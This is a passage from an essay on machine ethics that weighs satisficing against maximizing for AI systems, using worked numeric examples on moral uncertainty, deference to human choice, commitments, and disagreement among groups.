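An AI could hold back because it might be wrong about morality. *Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that an agent's credence (degree of confidence) in a moral prescription should depend on the context. Someone who diverts a trolley, killing one person to save five, usually knows nothing about any of them. The five might be escaped murderers, and the one might be a scientist close to a medical breakthrough. In some unfamiliar situations, the agent should be less confident in what its usual rule prescribes.

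Suppose an act is worth 10 if the AI's moral judgement is right and −30 if it is wrong. The AI can also ask someone who knows the answer, at a cost of 1, and will then act only if its judgement was right. If *c* is its credence that it is right, then

value of acting = 10*c* − 30(1 − *c*) = 40*c* − 30

value of asking = 10*c* − 1

Acting is better than asking only if *c* is more than 29/30, or about 97%. This threshold applies to confidence instead of goodness, and it comes from maximizing expected value. A satisficer that needed an expected value of only 5 could act at 87.5% confidence, even though asking would be better.

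An AI can't do this calculation when it can't identify where its moral judgement is likely to fail. Doubt then supports mild optimization, because the danger is again that the highest-scoring plan ranks first because of an error. Doubt doesn't support a moral permission to stop at a good enough outcome in either case, and it would disappear if everyone knew that the objective was correct.

### Leaving choices to people

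People may want to make some decisions themselves even when an AI would decide better. Gips suggests that an ethical robot might serve best as an adviser. *Why machines cannot be moral* argues, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) warns that people who rely on AI for moral answers may lose the ability to imagine better ways of living together.

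These arguments are about who decides, not how good the result has to be. Suppose someone's own choice of career would lead to a life worth 70, while an AI could steer them into one worth 90. A satisficer with a threshold of 60 could steer them or leave the choice to them. A maximizer steers them unless its objective also includes a large enough value for choosing for oneself. If that value is 25, leaving the choice to them scores 95, so the maximizer doesn't intervene. If it is only 10, leaving the choice to them scores 80, so the maximizer steers them. A firm limit on the AI's authority protects their choice in both cases.

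Such a limit might still serve a purpose if the AI's objective were perfect. Grau thinks that complaints about paternalism are justified even against the robots in the film *I, Robot*, which seem to be right that humanity needs protection from itself. He adds that paternalism offends people largely because paternalists often don't have their subjects' best interests in mind. A consequentialist would say that a perfect objective already includes everything important about choosing for oneself, so it needs no separate limit. The disagreement is over whether people's authority over their own lives is one good among others or a limit on how anyone may pursue the good.

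Other limits come from what an AI has agreed to do. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) studies simulated search-and-rescue agents that may help people they weren't assigned to rescue. It requires agents, among other things, to respond to the user's assignment, obey prohibitions such as those on entering hazardous areas, and keep accepted commitments whenever possible. If an agent on its way to one victim meets two more, its commitment is a reason to continue, whether or not saving one person would count as good enough.

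### When people disagree about what is good

Consequentialists who all want the best outcome can still rank outcomes differently. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) describes many "free variables" in consequentialist theories. Intuitions conflict about how to set these variables, and the paper treats this as a serious challenge to building such a theory into a machine. *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (Kenward and Sinclair, 2021) reports that the standard approach in industry is to look for a moral consensus and encode it.

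When groups disagree, a threshold can identify plans that all of them find acceptable, which maximizing can't easily do. Suppose three groups with different values each score four plans from 0 to 100, and each group considers a score of 60 or more acceptable.

| Plan | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Acceptable to all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 40 | 80 | No |
| B | 70 | 65 | 70 | 68.3 | Yes |
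| C | 95 | 30 | 90 | 71.7 | No |
| D | 75 | 70 | 75 | 73.3 | Yes |

An AI that maximizes the average chooses A, which the third group finds unacceptable. An AI that requires every group to find the plan acceptable chooses B or D. An average is meaningful only if 10 points represent the same amount of good to everyone. The second AI doesn't need to compare scores between groups, because each group can say for itself which plans it finds acceptable.

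Of the grounds for restraint that don't depend on sacrifice, this one gives the most support to satisficing. But the satisficing it supports is a floor for each group, which protects people from an AI that acts on values they reject. The rule needs an addition, because it permits B even though all three groups prefer D. Designers could forbid any plan when another is better for every group. If no plan meets every group's standards, the floors can't determine what the AI should do.
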